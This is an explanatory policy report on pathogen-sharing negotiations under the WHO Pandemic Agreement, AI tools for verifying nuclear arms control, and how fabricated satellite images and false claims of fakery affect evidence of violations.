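Some African institutions are building tools meant to serve their own officials first. WHO's Africa office has a system that lets health officials ask questions about preparedness data in plain language and see the sources for each answer, according to Africa Briefing's *WHO Africa unveils AI outbreak warning system*. In November 2025 the African Union's public health agency launched a platform for sharing genetic data within the continent, which African experts developed, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Launches Agari, a Continent-Wide Genomic Data Platform*. The infectious disease researcher Oladipo Kolawole wants African countries to go further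 and develop AI from their own genetic data, according to Peoples Gazette's *Africa must own genomic data, AI tools for public health, experts say* (2026).

Governments disagree about how soon they should have to report the pathogens they find. At the September 2026 round of talks, many of them, mostly rich, wanted countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union feared that a country might find one and not report it because it posed no active risk, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Other governments objected that researchers sometimes find new viruses in remote places where they pose no immediate danger to people, and wanted to assess the risk before notifying anyone. AI will probably make this disagreement worse, because cheaper analysis will lead to the discovery of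 many more such viruses, few of which will ever cause an outbreak.

### A missed deadline

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after an "arduous three-year negotiating process" (Greenup and Morich, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, 2025). They left the rules for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) to a working group, which had a year to write them.

The two sides began with very different positions. About 100 low- and middle-income countries wanted mandatory benefits in return for rapid sharing, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement on Hold*. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted complete standard contracts that would make benefit-sharing a condition of access from the start. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the EU and other industrialised countries objected that imposing full contractual duties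 at the earliest stages of research could slow research, burden small companies and drive users to get pathogens elsewhere.

On 30 April 2026 the 17-page draft annex still had 450 brackets, which mark disputed wording, according to the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International (KEI, 2026). WHO (2026) announced the next day that its members needed more time. In late May the World Health Assembly extended the talks and added legally binding contracts to the working group's mandate. Buder thinks this addition leaves less room for voluntary benefits. After a two-week round in November, member states committed to finishing by May 2027.

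The delegates had achieved more than the brackets suggest. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, notes in Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* that many had first needed to learn how laboratories and databases work. Delegates now widely accept that each sequence should carry a permanent identifier, but disagree about its purpose. The EU has also shown some willingness to accept structured benefits in international health emergencies short of a pandemic.

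Moon is more worried about agreements outside the talks. By late April 2026 the United States, which has left WHO, had signed nearly three dozen bilateral health deals that would require countries to share samples and data with it in return for aid. Countries with such deals can still share with WHO, but each additional way to obtain a virus gives manufacturers less reason to accept WHO's conditions.

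### Two designs for sharing data

In July 2026 the Africa Group and the EU each proposed a complete system. The table draws on Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, and on the EU's slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026).

| | Africa Group's federated model | EU's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Location of sequences | National or regional servers; users run analyses there and take away only the results | WHO-recognised databases, some open and some that require registration |
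| Conditions for users | Register once, then accept any terms that the country or region adds | The country providing the data chooses open access, access with a promise to sign a contract, or access only after signing |
| Manufacturer's duty to share benefits | Begins before access | Depends on the provider's choice |

Both designs rely on binding contracts with WHO and a network of recognised laboratories. Under the Africa Group's design, manufacturers would donate 10% of the resulting products and sell another 10% at cost. Critics say this design would be slow, but its supporters point to a European genetic data project that answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. That is fast enough for questions planned in advance, but researchers facing a new virus also want to check the raw sequences for errors and try unplanned analyses.

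The EU's design lets each country choose the terms on which it shares, but one country's choice can undermine the others'. Suppose a virus has spread to 30 countries, and 29 of them demand a contract before they share it. If the thirtieth chooses open access, every manufacturer can use its sequence and ignore the others' terms. A country's right to demand a contract is therefore valuable mainly while the virus has not spread beyond its borders. The Africa Group's design has the same problem, because a laboratory in Paris can sequence the virus from a sick traveller.

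*Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), by South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, objects on legal grounds that the annex cannot bind governments to share while leaving users free to decide whether to join. The objection was to an earlier draft, but it also applies to the EU's open option. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, an advocacy group, told Cullinan that the EU's design does not deliver even the benefits in the Pandemic Agreement.

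### Who has to register

The existing databases follow incompatible rules. GenBank, which the US government runs, lets anyone download sequences without registering. GISAID, where laboratories shared most of their coronavirus sequences during the pandemic, requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. The newer Pathoplexus lets scientists choose between open release and a period of restricted use. In 2026 Swiss-based researchers published a hantavirus sequence there without restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers restricted the use of their Ebola sequences.

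GenBank also exchanges data daily with partner databases in Europe and Japan, so a registration rule at one of them would achieve little unless the others adopted it too. Adam Strobeyko, a legal researcher who works with Moon, concludes that imposing one model on every database is technically and legally impossible.

Supporters of registration want to know who benefits from their data. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* criticizes the lack of any record of who downloaded a sequence Brazil had shared or which products it helped to create. Muhoozi's *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* (2026) reports that legal experts raised a similar objection to the hybrid model in October 2026, warning that anonymous access would make benefit sharing hard to enforce.

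Some scientists want registration for a different reason. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* describes a letter warning that anonymous access makes misuse harder to prevent and that advances in AI add to the danger. Both groups oppose anonymous access but would probably disagree about whom to admit, because a rule meant to secure benefits would admit anyone who signs the contract, while a security rule would also turn away some people willing to sign.

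Opponents see registration as a barrier to research. One compromise is a click-wrap agreement, in which users accept terms by clicking a button before downloading. Delegates were open to this by July 2026, according to *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), a summary of that summer's informal talks. They still disagreed about whether the terms should include benefit sharing. WHO's secretariat also noted that "legally binding" might mean consequences under WHO's own rules rather than in national courts. A user who broke the terms might then lose access to a database.

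Drug companies have generally favoured fast, unconditional access to pathogens and voluntary commitments on benefits. They can hold out for these terms if they expect to find a sequence elsewhere. Some delegations therefore suggested other incentives for companies to sign, such as research funding and help with clinical trials. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Pakistan, speaking for countries in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, objected that finding a sequence "somewhere" is no substitute for lawful and traceable access. That is true for a company that cares about legal certainty, but a company in a hurry may take the legal risk.

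### Sequences inside an AI model

AI raises the value of shared sequences because a model can learn from all of them together. A model trained on sequences from thousands of related viruses may find parts that rarely change and design a vaccine that targets those parts, possibly before the next outbreak. Even a sequence that nobody has looked at for years can contribute to such a model.

Negotiators knew about this early on. Australia, the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, and New Zealand suggested in *PABS Annex*, a submission from the start of the talks, that negotiators consider AI-generated sequences and the shift towards AI analysis. Yet neither the IGWG Bureau's first draft, *Draft PABS Annex Text* (2025), nor its March 2026 version, *Draft Annex* (2026), mentions AI or model training.

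The rules could still apply to AI companies. Under the March draft, a company that uses shared sequences commercially but manufactures nothing would have to sign a contract and make yearly payments. It would also have to choose at least one further contribution, such as technical assistance or licences for manufacturers in developing countries.

The March draft covers "genomic information generated from a pathogen", which probably does not include AI models trained on that information. The October draft might have included them, because it also covered information derived from genetic material. If a university trained a model on shared sequences and published it for research, a company could download the model without ever opening the database and argue that it owes nothing. The company could probably also patent a protein that the model designed, because the draft bars intellectual property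 claims only over sequences "in the form received".

Keeping sequences on national servers would not close this gap by itself. An AI developer could send a model to each server, train it on the local data and take the trained model away. The Oxford Martin School's *Decentralising disease surveillance and modelling approaches will support equitable infectious disease responses* (2026) presents such federated analysis as a way to respect legal limits on sharing raw data. But a rule that lets only results leave a country would also let the trained model leave, because the model is a result. The country would need terms covering what happens to the model afterwards.

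Tracing a product back to a sequence through an AI model is harder still. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for KEI, explains that training spreads what the model learns across numbers that all the sequences share, rather than storing each sequence as a separate record, and that later training changes those numbers again. Love concludes that nobody can prove that a particular sequence led to a particular AI-designed product, except in the rare cases where the model has memorised the sequence.

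In principle, a company could retrain the model without one country's sequences and compare the results. But if two neighbouring countries had uploaded nearly identical sequences, removing either set would make almost no difference, so neither country would get credit even if the model needed one of the two sets.

Love's argument is strongest for products that work against many viruses. It is much weaker for a vaccine against a single new virus, because the developer obviously needed that virus's sequence. The 20% target for pandemic products does not depend on tracing either, because it applies to any manufacturer that has signed a contract, whatever data it used. Tracing matters for deciding who has to sign, and for any payment that depends on how much a company used the data.

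### Benefits without tracing

Love proposes to enforce benefit sharing when companies sell products instead of when they obtain data. Governments would refuse to register pandemic products from any manufacturer that had no agreement with WHO, and sequences could then circulate freely. Like the trade measures in a climate club, this rule would apply to companies that never chose to join.

The threat may fail in a shortage, however. Suppose a manufacturer can make 100 million doses. Signing would oblige it to donate 10 million and sell another 10 million cheaply. If countries outside the scheme want 150 million doses at full price, the manufacturer can refuse to sign and still sell everything it makes. To enforce the rule, governments would have to turn away a vaccine during a pandemic, and the manufacturer has good reason to doubt that they would.

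Love accepts that governments might ignore the rule in an emergency, but argues that companies can replace a data source more easily than they can replace a large national market. The rule would be more credible if it also applied between emergencies to a company's ordinary products, which Love's draft excludes.

The Cali Fund, which governments created in 2024 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, seeks payments from whole industries, so no one has to trace which genetic sequence trained which AI model. Larger companies in sectors that benefit from genetic sequence data, including AI services, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company with $2 billion in revenue and $200 million in profit would pay $2 million either way.

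The Cali Fund's weakness is that companies pay voluntarily. It also raises money for conservation, whereas countries facing an outbreak need vaccines, which they may be unable to buy if every dose is already sold. A similar charge could still supply the financial part of PABS. Delegates have discussed subscription fees and a percentage of revenue, and some want the percentage to be mandatory.

Private agreements can be more specific. Basecamp Research (2024), a biotechnology company, announced that it would pay Cameroon royalties when anyone uses genetic data collected there to train AI models. Such a promise is easier to keep when one company controls both the data and the training, whereas the operators of a public database can't control how people use a sequence after downloading it.

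### Whether better detection has helped

Better detection has probably intensified the dispute a little so far. It makes outbreaks harder for a government to conceal but does not make its country any more certain to receive vaccines. When tests of aircraft wastewater or travellers provide a genetic sequence as well as a warning, they also weaken the source country's bargaining position.

AI did not create the underlying grievance, and even perfect surveillance would not remove it. Indonesia raised the issue in 2007. In November 2026, speaking for the Group for Equity, a bloc of mostly developing countries, it told the talks that no country wants its pandemic response to depend on charity.

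Pakistan told the same meeting that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". AI could help them see this by tracking vaccine production and deliveries as closely as it tracks outbreaks. A promise of 20% of production is hard to check unless WHO knows how much a factory is making, which it cannot learn from satellites and news reports. Under the March draft, WHO would publish a list of contracts and report on how companies carry them out, but the draft does not explicitly require manufacturers to disclose their output.

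## Technical tests of AI for monitoring nuclear weapons

Satellites can show how many missile silos a country has dug. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed that the United States and Russia use satellites to replace the on-site inspections of New START, which was about to expire. Researchers have also tested AI on surveillance footage, earthquake records and simulated warheads. Much of this work shows that a method is possible without measuring how often it fails.

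### Counting weapons from orbit

Morić and Korda call their approach "cooperative technical means". With national technical means, a state monitors its rival, which only agrees not to interfere. Under their proposal, the rival would also help by displaying its weapons when a satellite passes. Both sides would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging data on their weapons, so that analysts could compare what they see with a declared number.

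The scheme needs two kinds of satellite. Optical satellites take photographs, which requires daylight and clear skies. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, and they are good at picking out metal objects.

Silos are the easiest to count. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth and needs heavy equipment. Researchers outside government discovered 320 new Chinese silos in 2021 (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). But a silo may be empty, so the inspecting side would choose some silos and the host would have to open their doors within a set time. It could also ask the host to open the missile hatches of a submarine in port.

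Mobile launchers and bombers move around, so the host country would paint codes on them and leave them in the open at their bases, at least at agreed times. Radar satellites would monitor each air base in all weather, and an AI algorithm would detect, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct an optical satellite to read the codes.

Warheads are the hardest to count because one missile can carry several. Each warhead sits inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. The host country would uncover the nose of a chosen missile and leave the re-entry vehicles exposed until a satellite had passed.

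The two sides could avoid this display by counting a fixed number of warheads for every missile of a given type, as New START did for bombers. But if 100 missiles are each counted as carrying four warheads but can carry eight, the official total is 400 and the true total could be 800.

### How sharp the pictures must be

An image's resolution is the width of ground that each pixel covers. Morić and Korda reprint requirements that the US government published in 1996, some based on much older data. The table gives the resolution, in metres, that analysts need for each task.

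| Target | Find it | Identify its general type | Identify its exact type | Measure and describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine or ship | 10–30 | 4.5–6 | 0.6–1.5 | 0.3–1 |
| Aircraft | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Missile site | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Vehicle | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The best ordinary commercial images have a resolution of about 0.3 metres, which is enough to identify all four targets but not to describe an aircraft or vehicle in detail. Much coarser images can still be useful. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* reports that publicly available European images showed three or four Russian submarines in port in March 2023, a normal number, while Moscow was making nuclear threats.

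Looking inside a launcher is much harder. In one of Morić and Korda's images, taken at 0.3-metre resolution, five bumps are visible in a submarine's open missile tubes, but they could be missile canisters or just seals that keep water out. The fin that distinguishes a nuclear-capable B-52 from a non-nuclear one is about 0.3 metres long, so it would fill a single pixel at that resolution.

Government satellites take sharper pictures. A classified picture that President Trump posted online in 2019 revealed that American satellites could achieve a resolution of 0.1 metres or better. Morić and Korda think this could be enough to tell a loaded silo from an empty one in good weather, especially if the host lit the silo or painted the missile's cover a bright colour. But a host could cheat by putting an inflatable dummy in the silo.

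They also show an algorithm detecting and classifying aeroplanes and helicopters in radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. The demonstration is useful, but results from one base do not establish how often the algorithm would confuse a nuclear bomber with another large aircraft, or how it would perform at a base outside its training data.

### What stays hidden

Satellite images cannot show whether a displayed re-entry vehicle contains a warhead or is a decoy. The host has little reason to present a decoy as a warhead, because the decoy would count towards its own warhead limit, so the display gives the maximum number of warheads that the missile carries. A host would gain more by removing some re-entry vehicles before the display. Morić and Korda propose to prevent this by naming the missile too late for the host to alter it.

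A host could also act between satellite passes. Loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites have to pass more often than every 12 hours. A modest resolution of 2.5–4.5 metres is enough to see the support vehicles. Simulations that Morić cites suggest that commercial satellites alone could detect such an operation.

Warheads in storage are a bigger gap in monitoring. New START did not cover the short-range weapons that Russia and the United States keep, and its inspectors could not enter the storage bunkers. Comparing radar echoes from two satellite passes can help, because a truck that drives over soft ground between the passes changes the echo. Morić and Korda suggest covering access roads with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that any vehicle leaves a trace. AI would then alert analysts to unusual activity.

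Rain and snow disturb the ground too, so this method would probably produce many false alarms in a Russian winter. Morić and Korda also accept that a host could move a few weapons undetected, but argue that hiding a large build-up would become harder as satellites pass more often.

### Five violations among ten thousand sites

False alarms are a particular problem in a search for undeclared weapons because violations are rare. If 5 of 10,000 sites hide a violation, a detector that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites will produce about 5 true alerts and 100 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 20 will be correct.

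The alerts are a poor basis for an accusation, but they save analysts a lot of work. If each site takes 20 minutes to check, an analyst would need about 35 hours to check the alerts and more than 3,300 hours to check every site.

A second satellite pass helps a lot if the errors are random, such as those caused by an odd shadow. If analysts count only the sites that the detector flags twice, about 4.5 true alerts and 1 false alert remain, so roughly four in five are real. However, a second pass does not remove errors caused by objects that look like silos, such as water tanks. If half of the false alerts come from such lookalikes, about 50 of them remain after the second pass, and only about 1 alert in 12 is real.

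Another kind of sensor can remove many of the lookalikes because it makes different mistakes. Suppose a radar check clears 95% of them and confirms 90% of the real violations. That leaves two or three false alerts and about four true ones. Each alert is now much more credible, but the extra checks have also discarded about one of the five violations.

Human analysts can check other evidence, such as whether a site has a security fence or a road wide enough for a missile transporter. They can also wait for more images if the suspected violation is a silo that takes months to build, but a mobile launcher that leaves its shelter for an hour may appear in only one image. Analysts who have dismissed many false alerts in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

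Declarations also raise the share of alerts that are correct. If analysts check 200 declared bases, one of which hides a violation, the same detector produces about one true alert and two false ones. To do as well across all 10,000 sites, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% instead of 1%. Governments would still have to search undeclared sites, because a violator would prefer to use one.

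### Reviewing safeguards images

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency already uses machine learning to analyse satellite images and publications for activities that a country has failed to declare.

Software made for other purposes does not always suit nuclear monitoring. IAEA analysts Larson and Laffite (2022) noted in *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* that earlier programs for detecting buildings had concentrated on cities, whereas nuclear sites have buildings of many sizes and types. They presented a system for finding changes at such sites. A model in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets* found most of the target structures, with some false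 positives.

The IAEA also has more surveillance footage than its staff can easily review. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal models on this problem in *FatCat*. These models turn both pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that the numbers for a picture of a transport cask are close to those for the words "transport cask". An inspector can therefore type a description and retrieve the images that match it best, even if nobody has labelled them.

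The team tried its tools during a training exercise. The software searched the images for objects overnight, and the researchers presented the results to participants on the last day. The participants liked the typed searches, but their approval does not show how many suspicious movements the software would miss.

AI can analyze surveillance camera footage more easily than satellite images. The host country has agreed to the camera, and the view stays the same for years, so an unusual object stands out. Satellite images of a missile base vary with the angle and the weather, and the base's owner may not want it observed.

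### Listening for nuclear tests

Machine learning has produced clearer results on seismic data. In the early 2010s, Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth developed NET-VISA, a program for the test-ban treaty's monitoring network. Older software tried to group individual signals into events. NET-VISA looks for the set of events that best explains the records from all the stations, including those that detected nothing. It missed about 60% fewer events than the software then in use and found some that human analysts had overlooked.

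Analysts then have to work out what caused each event. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault, so they produce different mixtures of seismic waves. The difference is hard to measure when an event is tiny and few stations detect it, as with the two events in 2020 that American officials attributed to a Chinese test. Better software could extract more information from weak signals, but only if a station recorded them.

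A program that learns to recognise nuclear explosions also has few recent examples to train on. Most nuclear tests took place before the network existed, and North Korea's six were all at one site. A model trained mainly on those six might learn the effects of that site's geology rather than the general features of a nuclear explosion. Researchers can add data from earthquakes and mining blasts, which are plentiful, but these mostly teach the model what non-nuclear events look like.

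### Recognising a warhead without seeing its design

Inspectors have to get close to an object to find out whether it is a warhead, which brings back the transparency–security trade-off. Earlier zero-knowledge schemes compared each object with a template, a warhead that both sides accepted as genuine. But the inspector could not be sure the template was real, the host feared it would leak secrets, and each template worked only for warheads of the same design.

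*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the template with a neural network. The host first declares its nuclear material. The two sides then simulate measurements of many real and fake warheads, train the network together on those measurements, and seal the finished program.

During an inspection, a source fires neutrons at the object with enough energy to split uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, but too little to split much of the more common uranium-238. The neutrons released by the uranium pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has plugged in a secret random pattern. The pattern scrambles the image of the object. Behind the wall are 1,024 bubble detectors, filled with a gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The inspector enters the bubble counts into the network, which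 classifies the object as real or fake.

The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that an AI system can distinguish real warheads from decoys. But Lyu and colleagues tested the system only in simulations and gave no error rate. The fakes they illustrate are also quite crude. One has uranium that is 49% uranium-235 instead of 96%, and another is missing a third of its uranium. An inspected country that removed only a little material would be much harder to catch.

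The network also classifies loose pieces of uranium as a real warhead if their mass and composition match those of the warhead. Lyu and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests the network does not depend on secret details of the design. But it also means the test can detect whether there is enough bomb-grade uranium, but not whether it is in a warhead. Russia and the United States each have hundreds of tonnes of such uranium, so either could present a box of it for dismantlement and keep the warhead. Weapons that use plutonium would need a different test.

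The scheme may reveal more than its designers intend. Every wall has the same share of its holes plugged, so each weakens the signal by a similar amount. The inspector can therefore probably use the total number of bubbles to estimate roughly how much uranium-235 the object contains, even though its shape stays hidden.

Bubble detectors have no electronics that either side could tamper with, but the neural network runs on a computer, which partly removes this advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes another method that checks both a warhead's structure and composition and protects the secrets without relying on electronics or software. This method would reject the box of loose uranium. Rivals could also trust its protection of the secrets more easily, since neither side would have to search a program for hidden functions.

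### Training data and trust in software

Governments keep most of their best images of nuclear weapons secret, so outside researchers have few examples, and those few may mislead a model. If most pictures of Russian launchers show snow and most pictures of empty ground do not, the model may learn to look for snow. *Sara Al-Sayed*, a Union of Concerned Scientists profile of one of its research fellows, describes her work on how biased training data could distort the interpretation of images of nuclear forces. She and colleagues have also used video-game software to create artificial satellite images for a verification exercise. Such images can fill gaps in the data, but a model trained on them may learn quirks of the software that are absent from real photographs.

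AI is more useful for directing analysts to an image than for delivering a verdict, because a government can answer a photograph more easily than an accusation based only on a neural network's number. For example, it could explain that the object in the photograph is a fuel truck and invite another look. Morić and Korda note that commercial images would make this exchange easier, because governments could publish them without revealing what their own satellites can do. Fabricated images and disguised weapons could still mislead both the software and the public.

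For most satellite monitoring, neither side needs to accept the other's software, because each can analyse its own images in its own way. Acceptance matters when a program's output decides whether a host has passed an inspection, as in the Chinese scheme. Developing the program together, as Vaynman recommends, would help, but the inspector would have to trust the host's declarations, on which the simulations rest, instead of a template. Either side might also fear that the other had corrupted the training data so that the network would accept a particular fake. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, includes such data poisoning among the new risks but also identifies opportunities for AI in arms control.

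### Would such a deal be easier to negotiate?

Morić and Korda argue that an agreement without on-site inspections would be easier to negotiate and would do no political harm to any nuclear power. Foreign inspectors would not enter any bases, and a satellite hundreds of kilometres away cannot measure a warhead's dimensions or composition. The United States and the Soviet Union also observed the unratified SALT II limits until 1986 without on-site inspections.

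This precedent is strongest for counting launchers, which SALT II limited. Satellites and other intelligence can still do much of this counting without a rival's help. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US government had "high confidence" that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the limits, but it did not have the same confidence about small violations.

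The proposal mainly adds the ability to check for missiles inside silos and warheads on missiles, which depends on the host's cooperation. Russia would have to open silos at the United States' request and uncover its missiles for American satellites. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, he complained that the United States was trying to get to Russian nuclear facilities while seeking Russia's strategic defeat. Displaying missiles to a satellite is less intrusive than hosting a visit, but Russia could easily object to it for the same reason. Russia may also worry that the United States would use the images to target its mobile launchers.

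Restrictions on traffic at storage sites would be harder still, because they would affect Russia far more than the United States. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range nuclear weapons, compared with about 200 for the United States. China has historically been even more secretive about its forces.

The claim that this deal would be easier than New START's inspections is therefore plausible, but the deal would still be difficult. Daley points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. The dialogue on nuclear risks promised in Shenzhen falls far short of an agreement to open silo doors on request.

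The tools are still worth developing now. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) concludes from the history of nuclear verification that technical work should begin even when a political opportunity seems unlikely. Some of the most useful tests do not need a foreign partner. For example, the United States could hide dummy launchers at its own bases, then count how many its software finds and how many fuel trucks it wrongly flags as launchers.

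## Fabricated images and the credibility of evidence of violations

A satellite photograph of a hidden missile launcher is useful only if other governments believe it is genuine. Synthetic media can undermine that belief. A forger can fabricate a violation and cast suspicion on an innocent country, or edit a real violation out of an image. A guilty government can also benefit without forging anything, by calling a genuine photograph fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

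False accusations are most dangerous for governments that depend on images from others, because a country with its own satellites can photograph the site again. Hiding a violation with a doctored image is harder than making a false accusation, since the forger has to alter the image before the other side receives it. That risk is greatest when the inspected country handles the data, which is one reason the IAEA's surveillance cameras digitally sign their images. Any government can easily call evidence fake.

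### How forgery weakens genuine evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to estimate how much harm forgery can do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country has broken a treaty. An image that appears to show a violation emerges in 80% of cases where the country has broken the treaty and in 2% of cases where it has not. In 1,000 such cases, the 200 violations produce 160 images and the 800 innocent cases produce 16. An image therefore raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 91% (160 out of 176).

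If forgery raises the share of innocent cases that produce an incriminating image from 2% to 20%, those cases produce 160 images, as many as the real violations do. Seeing an image then raises the probability of a violation only to 50%. The effect depends on what people believe about forgery, so a government can weaken a damning photograph this much by persuading others that fakes are common, even if nobody is forging anything.

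Concealment makes a lack of evidence less reassuring. With the original numbers, the probability of a violation falls from 20% to about 5% if no image appears. If violators can halve the chance that an image appears, the probability of a violation falls only to 13%, and the other side will want more intrusive inspections. For this reason, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* predicts that technology that helps concealment will make agreements less likely.

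### Detecting generated satellite images

Software can spot most fakes that resemble its training data, but it does much worse on unfamiliar ones. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on a new collection of real and fake overhead images, then tested them on images from the same sources and on images from cameras and AI generators that were not in the training data.

| Detector | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | Real images accepted, new sources | Fakes caught, new sources |
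|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 82% | 93% | 72% |
| AIDE | 99% | 81% | 82% | 79% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 69% | 54% | 83% |

The detector Co-Spy wrongly flagged 46% of the real images from new sources as fake. A guilty government could discredit genuine evidence by running it through such a detector and publishing the result. Even with the most accurate detector on new sources, if one in ten images of a disputed site were fake, only about 53% of the flagged images would be fake.

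Small edits to real images are harder still to detect. A program for finding altered pixels scored 0.95 out of 1 on the collection it was trained on, but only 0.27 on the new collection. Training it on the new collection raised the lower score to 0.80. Some edits remained hard to detect, such as copying an object from one part of an image to another.

Large training sets do not necessarily help detectors catch new fakes. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) used about 134,000 images from two older collections. When Arndt and colleagues trained detectors on either of those collections, the detectors averaged only 60–64% accuracy on other collections, compared with 50% for guessing. A high score on the older collections is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a new fake.

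Disguised objects and corrupted training data can also fool automated image analysis. Monitoring agencies can limit the damage by keeping original files, comparing data from different kinds of sensors, and having people check important results.

People also often misjudge whether an image is real. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 US intelligence analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The analysts were right 72% of the time, and half an hour of training raised this by about 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from recognizing more of the real photographs as real, which is encouraging because earlier training had often made people too suspicious. However, the photographs were of people, and the skill may not carry over to satellite images.

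### Does calling evidence fake work?

The largest experiments on the liar's dividend concern politicians rather than treaties. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. In one experiment, about 44% of participants opposed the politician after reading a written report with no response. This fell to 32–34% when the politician called the report fake. In another experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

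False claims that a video was fake helped the politician in only one of four comparisons, but the experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 182 people, mostly students, watched a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Those who then read a claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read an apology.

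Some of this difference may arise because the apology admitted the offence, whereas Schiff's team compared false claims that a video was fake with silence. But the false claim also strengthened people's belief that the video had been manipulated, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Video probably no longer protects reliably against a false denial.

A satellite image may give even less protection. Most people can judge whether a politician sounds drunk, but they need an expert to tell them that a grey rectangle is a missile launcher, so their opinion depends on whether they trust the expert. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found something similar in online reactions to a fake recording of Sudan's army chief. Only 10.3% of comments mentioned the use of AI, and people mostly judged the recording by its source and their own politics. Governments have better information than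 the public, but they may find it easier to reject evidence when their voters already doubt it.

### Fake satellite images in the conflicts of 2025 and 2026

Soon after the US–Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the state-aligned Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" satellite images of an American radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. The "before" image was a Google Earth picture of a naval base in Bahrain, and the "after" image was an AI-altered version of it. Researchers noticed the same cars parked in the same places in both images, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

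The fake drew millions of views in several languages, but BBC Verify and other fact-checkers acted quickly and had debunked it by 3 March. By then, Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, had also found a hidden watermark from Google's AI tools in it. The fake kept circulating after the correction, and by 29 March the newspaper's post had over 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

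Iran had damaged the base in Bahrain, though not in the way the fake showed. AP's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) later used satellite images to document more than 115 missile and drone strikes on 26 sites. The fake showed the wrong place and details, but it correctly suggested that Iran could hit American bases. Exposing it could have made people doubt the real damage as well.

Other forgers impersonated real analysts to appear credible. An account posing as the Chinese satellite company MizarVision posted a picture of a Qatari refinery with copied plumes of smoke. In June 2025, after that year's conflict between India and Pakistan, people circulated a hazy picture that supposedly showed bomb damage at Srinagar airport. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that an analyst compared it with clear images from several days and found no change to the site.

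People also dismissed genuine evidence. After an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. Investigators confirmed the photograph was real. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, describe this as a reversal for a government that has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. In April, a commentator hostile to that government posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, presented as showing its crackdown on protesters in January. Alimardani and Rigot argue that once the picture was exposed as fake, it helped the government cast doubt on authentic records of the killings.

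Detection tools sometimes added to the confusion. The Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* reports that one tool labelled a genuine video of Israel's prime minister in a coffee shop 96.9% AI-generated, while others labelled it real. People also circulated heatmaps that looked like forensic analysis to discredit real pictures.

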